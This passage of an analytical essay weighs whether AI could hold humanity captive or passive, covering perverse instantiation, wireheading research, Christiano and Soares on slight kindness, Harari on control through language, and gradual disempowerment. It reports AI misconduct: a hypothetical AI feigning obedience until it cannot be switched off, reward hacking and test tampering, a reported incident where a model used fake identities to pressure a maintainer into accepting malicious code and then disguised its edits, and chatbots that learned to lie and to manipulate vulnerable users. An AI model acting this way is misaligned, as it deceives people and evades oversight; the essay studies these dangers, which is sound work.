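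In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being* (2026), the biophysicist Gregory Stock imagines how a "not-so-bright AI" might reason. If it ruled people openly, they might revolt. It could put down a revolt, but people have nuclear weapons and might do some damage first. It would do better to let them believe that it serves them and that everything is their own idea. They could then build power plants, memory and advanced chips for it, and mine the rare earths, a job it considers too messy for robots. They could also install monitors everywhere, carry their phones at all times and put their weapons under its control.

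Stock points out that people already work late to build server farms, and that countries compete to spend the most on them. This isn't evidence that an AI is deceiving them, and Stock offers none. Investors want profits, governments want an advantage over rivals, and engineers like the work. But his argument against captivity doesn't depend on deception. If people will build power plants for their own reasons, a machine that wants those plants has no reason to lock people up.

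The arrangement might not last. Stock also imagines an AI that grows tired of people, waits a hundred years while they hand over transport, factories and homes to it, and then switches itself off everywhere. Without power, water or transport, and with nobody left who knows how to farm by hand, 95% of people die within months. Later the machines restart and hunt down the survivors. Although it seems optimistic to rely on machinery surviving for years without maintenance, the plan would get rid of humanity without battle or captivity.

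Stock does not expect any of this to happen. He thinks AI has little reason to compete for a wet planet when space would suit it better, and he tells the story of the servants to show how little an AI would gain by enslaving or exterminating people. *Generation AI and the common future of biology and technology* (2025), Mindplex's review of his book, calls the book's view of human and AI evolution "refreshingly optimistic".

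The objection about the order of events is weaker if only a few people are held captive. Human rulers have often jailed a few opponents on their way to power while persuading or paying everyone else. Williamson's humanoids similarly operate only on the people who keep objecting. A machine might also combine captivity with persuasion, and an outside observer could mistake the result for control by persuasion alone.

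### If the costs are trivial

All these costs might be trivial for a far more capable machine. The prices above are for human nurses and guards using present technology, but a superintelligence could automate the care, grow better electrodes and find a drug that preserves muscle. In an economy a thousand times the size of today's, even the $377 trillion would be about 0.3% of output.

Physics does not rule out mass captivity. Food for eight billion people supplies about 775 gigawatts, while the Earth receives about 174 million gigawatts of sunlight. Even if crops turned only a thousandth of the light that fell on them into food, feeding everyone would take less than half a percent of the Earth's sunlight. Today's hospital bills therefore don't show that mass captivity is beyond the reach of every possible machine.

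The argument from order of events still holds despite this reply, at least for large-scale captivity. A machine becomes that rich after it has won, or after people have given it control of most of the economy. Until then, it has to get along with people who can refuse to cooperate. Human labor is also worth most to it during this period.

The argument that captivity takes too many resources only partly holds for a machine that has plenty of them. Such a machine would still need a motive to keep people in pods. But if every option took little of what it had, it could choose by reliability, and a locked pod controls people more reliably than a persuasive chatbot. Killing people would be more reliable still and would take less upkeep, so the machine would choose captivity only if it had some reason to want people alive.

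## The view that machines might keep humans alive and passive

A machine has a reason to keep people alive if its goal is about people. Suppose its developers wanted it to make everyone happy, but its actual goal captured only part of what they meant by happiness. The machine could not meet that goal by replacing people with something that needs fewer resources. It might not leave them alone either, since people who run their own lives are often unhappy. This is the strongest case for something like the film's outcome, and it does not require the machine to be hostile or to use its captives for heat, work or data.

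### From smiles to electrodes

Bostrom calls this kind of failure *perverse instantiation*, meaning that a machine fulfills the letter of a goal in a way its authors would reject. His main example comes from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which John Danaher summarizes for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The programmers keep improving the goal, and the machine keeps finding a bad way to achieve it:

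1. The goal is "make us smile". The machine paralyzes people's facial muscles in a permanent beaming smile.
2. The programmers rule out direct interference with the facial muscles. The machine stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles.
3. The goal becomes "make us happy". The machine implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers and leaves them on.

The programmers were thinking of jokes and never considered paralysis, because people share assumptions that rule it out without anyone mentioning it. A machine without those assumptions may simply compare how well each method works, and paralysis works even on people who don't find jokes funny.

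Happiness is a much better goal than smiling, but the result is hardly better. Danaher quotes Yudkowsky's comparison that dialing nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly doesn't connect you to somebody 90% similar to him.

Someone in permanent bliss would probably not feed or protect themselves, so the machine would have to do it. Their life would be much like life in a Matrix pod, except that the machine would keep them sedated and would not need to deceive them with a simulated 1999. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes a similar scenario from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. A superintelligence told to maximize human happiness might find it easier to rewire people to be happiest "sitting quietly in jars" than to run a utopia for them.

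Mass captivity would require a machine that works extremely well but has the wrong goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to this part of Bostrom's book, compares two ways of getting a GPS wrong. If you type in the wrong address, it directs you efficiently to the wrong place, but if you cross its wires, it probably doesn't work at all.

To produce captives, a machine's goal must also refer to living human beings and be wrong only about the condition they should be in. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, programmers train an AI to recognize smiling human faces, and it covers the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm imagine a machine that maximizes pleasure by running trillions of digital minds, each repeating one pleasant experience. Neither goal requires keeping humans alive. Few goals seem likely to go wrong in the specific way that would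 produce captives, although developers would be aiming for something close to such a goal, since they want their systems to serve actual people.

Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), suggests that a machine rewarded for human happiness might alter people so that they are perfectly happy with the world as it is. But it might also find a way to increase its reward without making anyone happy. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, rated its rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule earned a very high rating by doing nothing except adding itself to the list of contributors to highly rated rules. A superintelligence that could do the equivalent would no longer need happy people, and Yampolskiy warns that it might kill everyone to protect its supply of reward.

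### Factory farms

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a machine that valued people for one feature would keep them with as few resources as possible. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* compares such people to animals on factory farms. Egg farm executives care mainly about the number of eggs, and the cheapest way to produce them keeps hens in very unpleasant conditions. Farmers have also changed the animals. Some modern chickens grow breasts so large that the birds cannot walk, and cattle farmers don't let their animals choose their own mates.

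A machine that valued only people's happiness might treat them similarly. It would store them close together and breed them, or edit their genes, to respond more strongly to the electrodes. It might prefer small people, who eat less. None of this would conflict with its goal, because the goal doesn't include space, friendship or children.

Hens suffer because the number of eggs they lay is a poor guide to how they feel. If the machine's product were happiness, its captives might feel wonderful, or at least score well on whatever the machine measured. The machine would still use as few resources on them as the score allowed. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that farms face some pressure to treat chickens better, but only because some people care about chickens as well as eggs. To treat its captives better, a machine would likewise need to care about people as well as its product.

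Farms may also disappear when a substitute becomes available. Several startups are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed, there will be far fewer cows. But if a machine's goal specifies living humans, nothing else can substitute for them, so a farm of humans could last as long as the machine.

### What brain stimulation does to behavior

Researchers have already tried the last step of Bostrom's example on animals and a few people. Producing pleasure or reward by stimulating the brain directly, without the things that normally cause it, is called *wireheading*, after the wires in the heads of laboratory rats.

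James Olds and Peter Milner discovered at McGill University that rats will seek out a weak electric current deep in the brain, and published the finding in 1954. According to *On ‘modified human agents’*, a history of the neuroscientist John Lilly, a rat that had received the current kept returning to the place where this had happened, as if looking for more. Olds and Milner then gave rats a lever that switched on the current, and the animals pressed it tirelessly.

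*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reviews later experiments on the medial forebrain bundle, a nerve tract in the reward system. Rats will run uphill over hurdles or endure shocks from an electrified grid to reach a lever that stimulates this tract. With unlimited access, they may press it for 24 hours or more, until they drop from exhaustion. The review also includes an unpublished anecdote, consistent with the rat results, about macaques that would not let go of the device that triggered the stimulation. A mechanic at the air-force base where the experiment took place had to rig up a motor for retracting landing gear to pull it away from them.

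Popular accounts go further than the evidence. Yampolskiy writes that stimulation completely displaced the rats' interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and led to early death. *Dopamine and Beyond* claims only that rats will pursue the stimulation in preference to food and water, which does not mean they lose all interest in eating and drinking.

Mice also seem to have more control over the habit than the exhausted rats suggest. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, let mice press a lever to activate their dopamine neurons with a laser. Unlike with food, the mice did not become sated and stop. But when the researchers changed the number of presses needed for each stimulation, the mice adjusted their pressing, which suggests they were keeping the stimulation at a certain rate. In *Superior colliculus modulates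 the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, every third stimulation came with a foot shock, for an hour a day over three days. Some mice carried on regardless, while others quickly cut back.

There are far fewer human cases. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) discusses a 1963 experiment in which Robert Heath's group at Tulane University implanted electrodes in eight structures of a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button to activate them. The published report never says that he consented. Koivuniemi and Otto also describe a reserved epileptic patient of José Delgado and his collaborators who became friendly and talkative within 30 seconds of stimulation, then joked and sang loudly for about two minutes. His euphoria lasted about ten minutes, and the same change occurred in three sessions.

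Surgeons do something close to the second round of Bostrom's example when they implant electrodes for deep brain stimulation, a treatment for tremor and some psychiatric illnesses. They watch for signs such as a reflexive smile to judge what the current is doing, because they cannot reliably predict its effect. One man received electrodes in his reward circuit to treat anxiety. His anxiety did not improve, but he became less dependent on alcohol. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein wrote *Brain Control* largely to discredit the idea that electrodes could direct a person's thoughts, choices or actions. A machine might learn to do better, but present methods are far from reliably producing bliss in everyone.

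Animals that work hard for stimulation may not enjoy it, either. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* distinguishes liking a reward from wanting it. When ordinary people take L-DOPA, a drug that produces surges of dopamine in the brain, they do not report more pleasure. With amphetamine, the size of the surge predicts how much people like the drug only poorly, though it is a good predictor of how much more they want. The "dopamine drip" in many retellings of Bostrom's argument might therefore cause craving without happiness. If a machine measured happiness by how hard people worked for the next dose, it could count widespread addiction as complete success.

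A rat that leaps over hurdles to reach a lever that delivers stimulation doesn't look passive either. *Dopamine and Beyond* describes it as a mirror image of a depressed patient. To keep people passive, the machine would have to take away the lever and stimulate them for decades without their asking. The rat experiments show that stimulation can take over an animal's behavior for a day or so, but they can't show whether it would keep a person content for a lifetime.

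### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore thinks the scenario contradicts itself. The machine is supposed to be so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it concludes that being kind to people means forcing them into bottles. He says most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

Loosemore illustrates the point with an imaginary conversation in which the programmers tell the machine that its reasoning can go wrong, that the dopamine plan results from a design error, and that it should stop. An intelligent machine would already know that it makes mistakes, because its concepts have vague edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short for lack of time. It could dismiss the programmers only by treating its own conclusions as infallible, which contradicts what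 it knows about itself. Loosemore expects a machine built this way to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh a great many weak constraints at once, so that no single badly written goal could control its behavior. He adds that about seven billion people are working examples of such a design, and that there are no working examples of the rigid logical kind.

Bostrom replies that the machine may fully understand that its programmers did not want electrodes. But its goal is to make people happy, so it "will care about what we meant only instrumentally". It might even use its understanding to appear obedient until nobody could switch it off.

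Whether this reply works depends on what the programmers say is wrong. If they say that electrodes don't make people happy, they are disputing a fact that matters to the machine's goal, and it should take the objection into account. But if they say that they gave it the wrong goal, it can agree and still pursue that goal. Similarly, people understand that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to children, yet they use contraception without feeling that they have made a logical error.

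The reply holds for goals in general, but Loosemore is right on a narrower point. The passage he attacks describes a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence", and a benevolent machine would not put people in bottles when they begged it to stop. He also asks why the program could not include a part that checks each plan with the programmers first. Yudkowsky had answered that a machine told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why it would rewire them before asking. His objection is good if the machine must obey a rule to ask first, but Yudkowsky is right if the programmers' approval is just another quantity to maximize. Nobody has shown how to guarantee that a superintelligence would keep treating asking first as a rule.

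Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, offers a different reason for hope. He argues that nobody can fully specify a complex goal, so a superintelligence would have to learn its goal. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether a clip 20 nanometers long counts, or whether anything counts as a paperclip once no paper or people are left. To settle such questions, the machine must look for the version of the goal that best fits its other beliefs and goals, and this search could involve ethical reasoning. A machine told to make people happy would likewise have to decide whether a person hooked up to electrodes is happy. Petersen admits that coherence alone may not be enough, since a perfectly consistent Caligula could want to maximize suffering.

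### What language models change

Bostrom and Loosemore were both writing in 2014, mostly about machines whose goals programmers would write in code. Developers make today's language models differently, by first training a network on an enormous amount of human text and then training it further to be helpful. The network learns a great deal from the text about what people mean, and the finished model responds to a request to make you smile by telling you a joke.

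This weakens the older argument considerably. That argument depended partly on timing, because programmers had to fix the goal before the machine could understand it, and once it did, it would have no reason to change. With language models, much of the understanding comes first, and developers can use it when they shape the model's behavior. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* adds that developers need a system that follows instructions in safe ways, which leaves more room for error than needing one whose long-term goals would stay safe however hard it pursued them.

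Still, a model can understand an intention without acting on it. Training rewards behavior that scores well, which is not always the behavior developers wanted. Coding models have sometimes passed a test by tampering with it, even though they could have explained that the user wanted a working program. If a far more capable system learned to pursue people's reported satisfaction in the same way, it could end up implanting electrodes in their brains, as in Bostrom's example, even if nobody had told it to "make us happy".

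Following human intentions also offers no protection against bad ones. If a government clearly told a perfectly obedient system to keep the population sedated, the system would understand and comply, holding people captive on human orders.

### The dispute over slight kindness

A machine might also spare people because it cared about them a little. Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a machine with no concern for people would kill them for resources and to stop them from building a rival. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment that the resources at stake are tiny. He guesses that killing everyone would give a machine a trillionth to a billionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth livable would delay its expansion by about a month.

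A rough calculation supports him. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so a machine that collected all the rest would lose less than a billionth of the total by leaving the Earth its sunlight.

Keeping humans alive would take such a small share of an AI's resources that even a faint preference for doing so could be enough. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that to protect the environment, or to honor gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would care less than this about the civilization that built it.

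He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. He thinks most of the deaths would come from conflict. AI systems at war with each other might grab resources they would not otherwise need, and a weak system might kill people because it had no safer way to control them. Some systems might also dislike people, or want the Earth in particular for a giant data center.

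Soares agrees that a machine might well care slightly about something resembling humans, but he doubts that we would like the outcome. People who care about nature might, if they could, redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals, and it would no longer be the nature they started with. A machine could similarly replace us with an improved imitation, which Soares counts as killing us. It could also grant wishes to people not wise enough to use them. Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes checking whether the other party objects. Most humans trying to help a weaker species, he argues, would try something else if its members hated the plan.

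During this exchange, Soares moved slightly toward the view that a misaligned AI might keep people alive but warp them, and he thought the argument might support a probability of at least one in a thousand. This outcome is the closest to the film, since the survivors Christiano describes could mostly live ordinary lives.

The amount of sunlight people need to survive suggests why a machine that cared slightly about them might confine them. Even with inefficient crops, growing food for everyone would take less than half a percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A machine that cared only about keeping people alive would have a reason to leave them just that much, while one that cared even slightly about what they wanted could easily leave them all of it.

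Yudkowsky and Soares still consider extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the alternatives to what might happen to someone about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the drinker's life but leave them paralyzed from the neck down, which is no reason to drink. Their confidence depends on the claim that even slight care of the right kind is very hard to produce. Christiano's objection to that claim seems strong, because humans are the only clear example of a highly intelligent species and they do have some concern for weaker creatures, though one example can't support much confidence in either direction.

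### Zoos and pets

A machine that kept people alive out of mild interest might house them in something more like a zoo than a farm. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a "zookeeper" future in *Life 3.0* (2017). An all-powerful AI keeps some humans as curiosities that take few resources, much as people keep pandas. The humans feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Tegmark points out that people design zoos more for visitors than for pandas, so the humans' lives would probably be less fulfilling than they could be.

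A zoo only partly resembles the Matrix-style scenario. Its keeper has a reason to hold living animals, but the animals can usually see the fence. The keeper would have to hide the fence or drug the animals for the zoo to match the scenario.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, the machines might decide to keep us as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even this would be a disaster, however kind the owner. He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to take their interests into account, even if it never interferes. For example, a dog may be free to roam the house, but only because its owner allows it.

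Sparrow argues that even if a friendly AI asked people what they wanted and did only that, they would also need the power to stop it if it no longer listened in order to be free, just as citizens can ultimately overthrow a government. By assumption, nobody can overthrow a superintelligence. He expects that people would learn to flatter the machine and avoid annoying it, as they do around a powerful boss. He allows that we might remain free if the machine's design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm us, but he doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence.

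People who think freedom means only the absence of actual interference will not be persuaded. On their view, a pet is free if nobody ever stops it from doing anything. But they would have to say the same of a slave whose master happened never to give an order, which is the case Pettit's account handles best. If Sparrow is right, a machine could take away everyone's freedom while they walked around, worked and argued as they do now, without pods, drugs or a false world.

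## The view that language gives enough control without bodies or autonomy

In *The Matrix*, the machines take physical control of people's brains and then feed them a false world. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks a machine could skip the first step, because people already live among things that exist only in words. He argued this in a talk, *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (2023), in an essay for The Economist that Ynetnews reprinted as *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, and in his book *Nexus* (2024), where he writes that to manipulate humans "there is no need to physically hook brains to computers" (quoted in the Taipei Times, 2024).

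Harari argues that human institutions consist largely of language. Laws, gods and human rights exist because people tell each other about them. More than 90% of money is only information in computers, and it has value because people believe the stories that bankers and finance ministers tell about it. Harari concludes that software with a better command of language than the average person has the means to control every institution, "from banks to temples". It could write scriptures for new cults, or become the one adviser people consult about everything. People might then live behind a "curtain of illusions" that they could not tear away or even notice. The software could also get humans to carry out any violence it required.

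Skill with language isn't enough for control, because institutions respond to words mostly based on who says them. A judge can send someone to prison by saying "five years", but an actor can't, even with a more impressive delivery. Similarly, a bank transfers money for the account holder, not for a more eloquent caller. Software would therefore need authority as well as fluency. It could impersonate someone who has authority or win that person's trust, or people could simply give it the authority.

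Another limit is that a false story is hard to keep up once people test it against something the storyteller doesn't control. Harari cites Bernie Madoff as an extremely capable storyteller, but Madoff's fraud collapsed in 2008 when his clients asked for more money than he had.

A weaker version of the view could still be true. It holds that software can act through people without having a body, change their beliefs without planning to, and do both without being conscious. Harari states the claims about bodies and consciousness explicitly, but he only implies the one about planning, when he blames simple social media algorithms for polarizing societies.

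### Acting through people without a body

Harari's best-known example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who publicly claimed in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Google fired him. Harari thinks Lemoine was probably wrong, but finds it striking that he would risk a lucrative job for a chatbot, and asks what else AI could induce people to do.

This is weak evidence of control, because Lemoine was one engineer and his sacrifice gained LaMDA nothing. But the case shows that a chatbot can inspire loyalty without hiding what it is. Harari's first proposal for regulation, requiring AI systems to disclose that they are AI, would not have helped Lemoine, who already knew he was talking to an AI.

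Disclosure would matter more where software pretends to be a person. According to the Social Science Research Council, *Nexus* includes an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4 deceived a human to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep software out.

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, a model went beyond the task and acted against real people or organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

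In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who maintain the project, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no real-world harm.

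Nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone, or not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. The institute doesn't think the faulty prompt fully explains the behavior, because the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had the instructions it needed.

In October the institute published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the incident in a simulation. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With more of this information, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked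 in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm.

Anthropic (2026) describes a similar incident outside a test. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used code library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

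In both incidents, software with no body used only text to try to change what a person did. Both targets decide, largely from strangers' messages, which code goes into programs that many other people run. Software that persuades one such person can affect all of those users without persuading any of them. This is the best support for Harari's master key, and it suggests that gatekeepers are more exposed than the general public. But the attempt on the maintainer failed because he was suspicious. The institute says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

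The July test is no evidence that software can do without autonomy. Mythos 5 pursued a goal through many steps that nobody had directed.

### Changing beliefs without a plan

Systems that learn from people's reactions are better examples of influence without a plan. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which are usually designed to maximize clicks or something similar. An algorithm can get more clicks by showing people what they already like or by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell argues that algorithms with a long-term objective will learn to change people in this way.

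A hypothetical example shows why the long term matters. Suppose a user sees ten posts a day and clicks on 10% of a varied selection, or 100 clicks in 100 days. The same user at first clicks on only 5% of angry political posts, but after 20 days of seeing nothing else, clicks on 20%. Angry posts then bring 10 clicks in the first 20 days and 160 in the remaining 80, for a total of 170. An algorithm that counts only the next click would never start showing only angry posts, because 5% is less than 10%. An algorithm that learns from months of clicks would come to favor them, even with no representation of anger or of what a person is.

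Such an algorithm has a little autonomy, since it chooses each post without a person directing it, but it does not need to intend to change anyone's politics. Russell argues from these incentives and says only that the effect may be contributing to polarization. How well his argument fits a particular platform depends on how far ahead its algorithm optimizes.

Even an algorithm that optimizes only for the short term can change people as a side effect of what it measures. In a passage from *Nexus* quoted by the Australian Book Review, Harari complains that algorithms reduced love, hate and outrage to "engagement", and so ranked an hour of lies above ten minutes of truth. An algorithm that measured only time spent would produce that ranking whatever the content.

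Chatbots can learn from approval in a similar way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small language model that developers had already trained to be safe, and let it talk to simulated users who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, they adjusted the model towards the answers that had earned approval, then repeated the process. The model could discover better-rated answers only through random variation in what it wrote. Harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds:

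- When a booking failed, the model learned to tell the user that it had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.
- When users wanted support for drug use or violence, it learned to encourage them.
- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

The researchers then changed the simulated users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a service with 100 million users, 2% would be two million people. A tester who behaved like the other 98% would notice nothing wrong. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original. Adding safety training reduced the harm only a little. Filtering out bad conversations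 worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the model to manipulate users more subtly.

The users in this experiment were language models, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones hinted at their gullibility more strongly than real people would. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. It is also unclear whether the model had a plan. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning, most of what it wrote justified whatever training had rewarded, but some was consistent with deliberate strategy.

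### Where flattery comes from

Ordinary chatbots already flatter people, which researchers call sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes a comparison of 11 models with humans. On average, the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than humans did, and in 48% of cases they endorsed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

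The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. Developers often train a model on human choices between pairs of answers, and if people tend to choose the answer that agrees with them, the model learns to agree. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimize chatbots for users' well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable result and points out that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that were too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how this training could strengthen agreement with the user's stance, but notes that it is often unclear whether the cause is the learned reward, the training algorithm or both.

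Two papers from November 2026 weaken this explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured sycophancy in three families of open models at successive stages of training, and concluded that training on human choices plays only a secondary role in causing it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that the answers people prefer are only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest differences often occur where agreement is appropriate. So people may be less fond of flattery than the usual account implies, and developers' choices at other stages may matter more.

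Sycophancy might also come from imitation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that the simplest way for a language model to become manipulative is to copy the manipulative writing in its training data. The cause matters for fixing the problem, but none of these explanations requires the model to have a plan.

However, flattery is a poor way to steer a population. A flattering chatbot agrees with socialists and conservatives alike, so it makes both more certain of their views without moving them toward a common belief. It can still do great harm to an individual. *Position* cites reports of conversations in which a chatbot kept affirming the ideas of frightened or uncertain users as those ideas grew more detached from reality, though the ideas came largely from the users themselves. Chatbots would produce the film's passive population only if the behavior they were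 rewarded for encouraged passivity itself, which could happen if passive people spent more time with the product.

### Influence without consciousness

Harari sees no sign that AI has feelings, but argues that it can create intimacy without them as long as people feel attached to it. This is the easiest of the claims to accept. Orchids have no nervous system, but some look and smell so much like female bees that male bees try to mate with them and carry away pollen.

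Whether this counts as deception depends partly on the definition. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) discusses a broad definition on which an AI system deceives whenever its outputs are false or lead to false beliefs, whether or not it intends anything. This avoids hard questions about machine minds, but it also counts honest mistakes as deception, so a broken thermometer would deceive anyone who read it.

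A more useful distinction is whether the falsehood persists because it works. A faulty thermometer gives everyone the same wrong reading, and the error does not benefit it. The model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to lie about bookings because the lies earned approval, and it encouraged bad habits only in the users who would reward it. Orchids' deception also persists because it works, since those that fool more bees leave more offspring. A system can deceive in this way without being conscious, and this kind of system also gets better at misleading people over time.

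The July test supports the same conclusion. The institute could not say how far Mythos 5 believed its situation was a fictional exercise, but the maintainer faced the same pressure from the same fake accounts whatever the model believed.

### People who use persuasive AI

If a persuasive system has no goals of its own, people can supply them. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), written two years before ChatGPT, describes several kinds of software that could help them persuade others. One kind would analyze which messages work on which audiences, and another would choose what people read. Chatbots could keep millions of users talking and later try to change their minds. A "coach" would read someone's past conversations with a target and suggest what to say next.

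Kokotajlo argues that such tools don't need to be very powerful to matter. He gives the example of software that makes an idea spread 10% better. If that advantage applies at every round of sharing and there are still new people to reach, after 20 rounds the idea has about 6.7 times (1.1²⁰) as many copies as it would have had without the software.

He also expects people to use the tools on themselves. In his most extreme example, which he considers very unrealistic, people program a tool to make its audience devote their lives to producing paperclips, try it on themselves as a joke, and become so taken with paperclips that they keep using it. But he thinks many people will use persuasive software to strengthen the beliefs they already hold, much as they now choose newspapers that match their views.

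A reader of the post objected that persuaders compete, so the winning ideas will be ones people find attractive, and making paperclips is not such an idea. Kokotajlo agreed but saw no reason to expect the most attractive ideas to be good. He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defenses to improve with them, leaving people somewhat, but not massively, worse at reasoning together. He later regretted putting "AI takeover" in the subtitle, after another reader said that the post seemed to be about some humans gaining power over others. That outcome may be the more likely danger, but it differs from the film, where no human is in charge.

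### Cars, robots and agents since 2023

In his April 2023 talk, Harari conceded that AI was still far from moving around the physical world as well as people do. He said the date when self-driving vehicles would dominate the roads kept slipping. They still don't, but Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

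Robots have also improved. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, in a proof of concept. Language models built for conversation can also control a body, at least in simulation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had such models control a simulated humanoid, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

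Autonomy has also grown since early 2023, when chatbots mostly answered one message at a time. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that people increasingly use models for long, unsupervised tasks, and the unsanctioned activity in July took place over four days.

This is consistent with Harari's argument, which was only that AI doesn't need bodies, but robots would reduce how much a machine has to rely on people. Suppose a plan needs the help of 100 people, each with an independent 90% chance of agreeing, and fails if anyone refuses. The chance that all 100 agree is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. If robots can do 95 of the jobs, only five people have to agree, and the chance rises to 59%. Real plans can survive some refusals, and machines could replace people who refuse. Even so, persuasion is much more dangerous when it has to work on only a few people.

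People can also still stop machines with words. In November 2026, after several Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure, California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country. The order worked because the people running Waymo obeyed it. Much of Harari's argument depends on who will be able to give such orders and whom they will listen to.

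### What prophets and advertisers could not do

Harari says that prophets, poets and politicians have used language to control people for thousands of years. One could reply that AI is just one more persuader. If language were enough for total control, some prophet should have achieved it by now. None has, because listeners had their own interests and prophets usually had rivals.

AI removes some of the limits on earlier persuaders. A preacher or a salesman could adapt to a listener and answer objections, but only with one person at a time. At 24 conversations a day, talking once with each of 100 million people would take more than 11,000 years. Printing and television reached millions but gave them all the same message. Online advertisers could tailor the message, but their advertisements could not reply. A chatbot can reach millions, adapt to each of them and reply. Harari adds that arguing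 with a bot will not change its declared opinions, but each conversation may help it to change ours.

Harari also claims that AI is the first tool to create new ideas, since a printing press can only copy what somebody has written. This difference is real, but it matters less to the audience, who have always heard new ideas from other people. People still care about their own interests and distrust strangers who want something. Unlike a poster, a conversation also lets them ask awkward questions. Experiments are the way to find out how much tailoring and conversation add to persuasion.

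Harari's curtain also requires that people have nothing to compare the illusion with. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* warns that if AI displaced every other source of information, nobody would be able to correct its errors. The review adds that democracies spread information and decisions among many people, which makes it harder for an AI to gain pervasive control. Competition between AI systems might help in the same way, and Harari expects them to compete for people's affection. If one company's chatbot lied about a rival's product, the rival's chatbot might correct it. But competition would not expose a bias shared by all the systems, which developers train in similar ways on similar text.

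## The view that people could become passive without a captor

Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them, without anyone seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if AI improves only incrementally and each system does roughly what its owner asked. Unlike in *The Matrix*, nobody in their account builds pods or plans a deception. The closest parallel in fiction is Forster's Machine, which people built to serve them and could no longer live without.

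### Why institutions serve people

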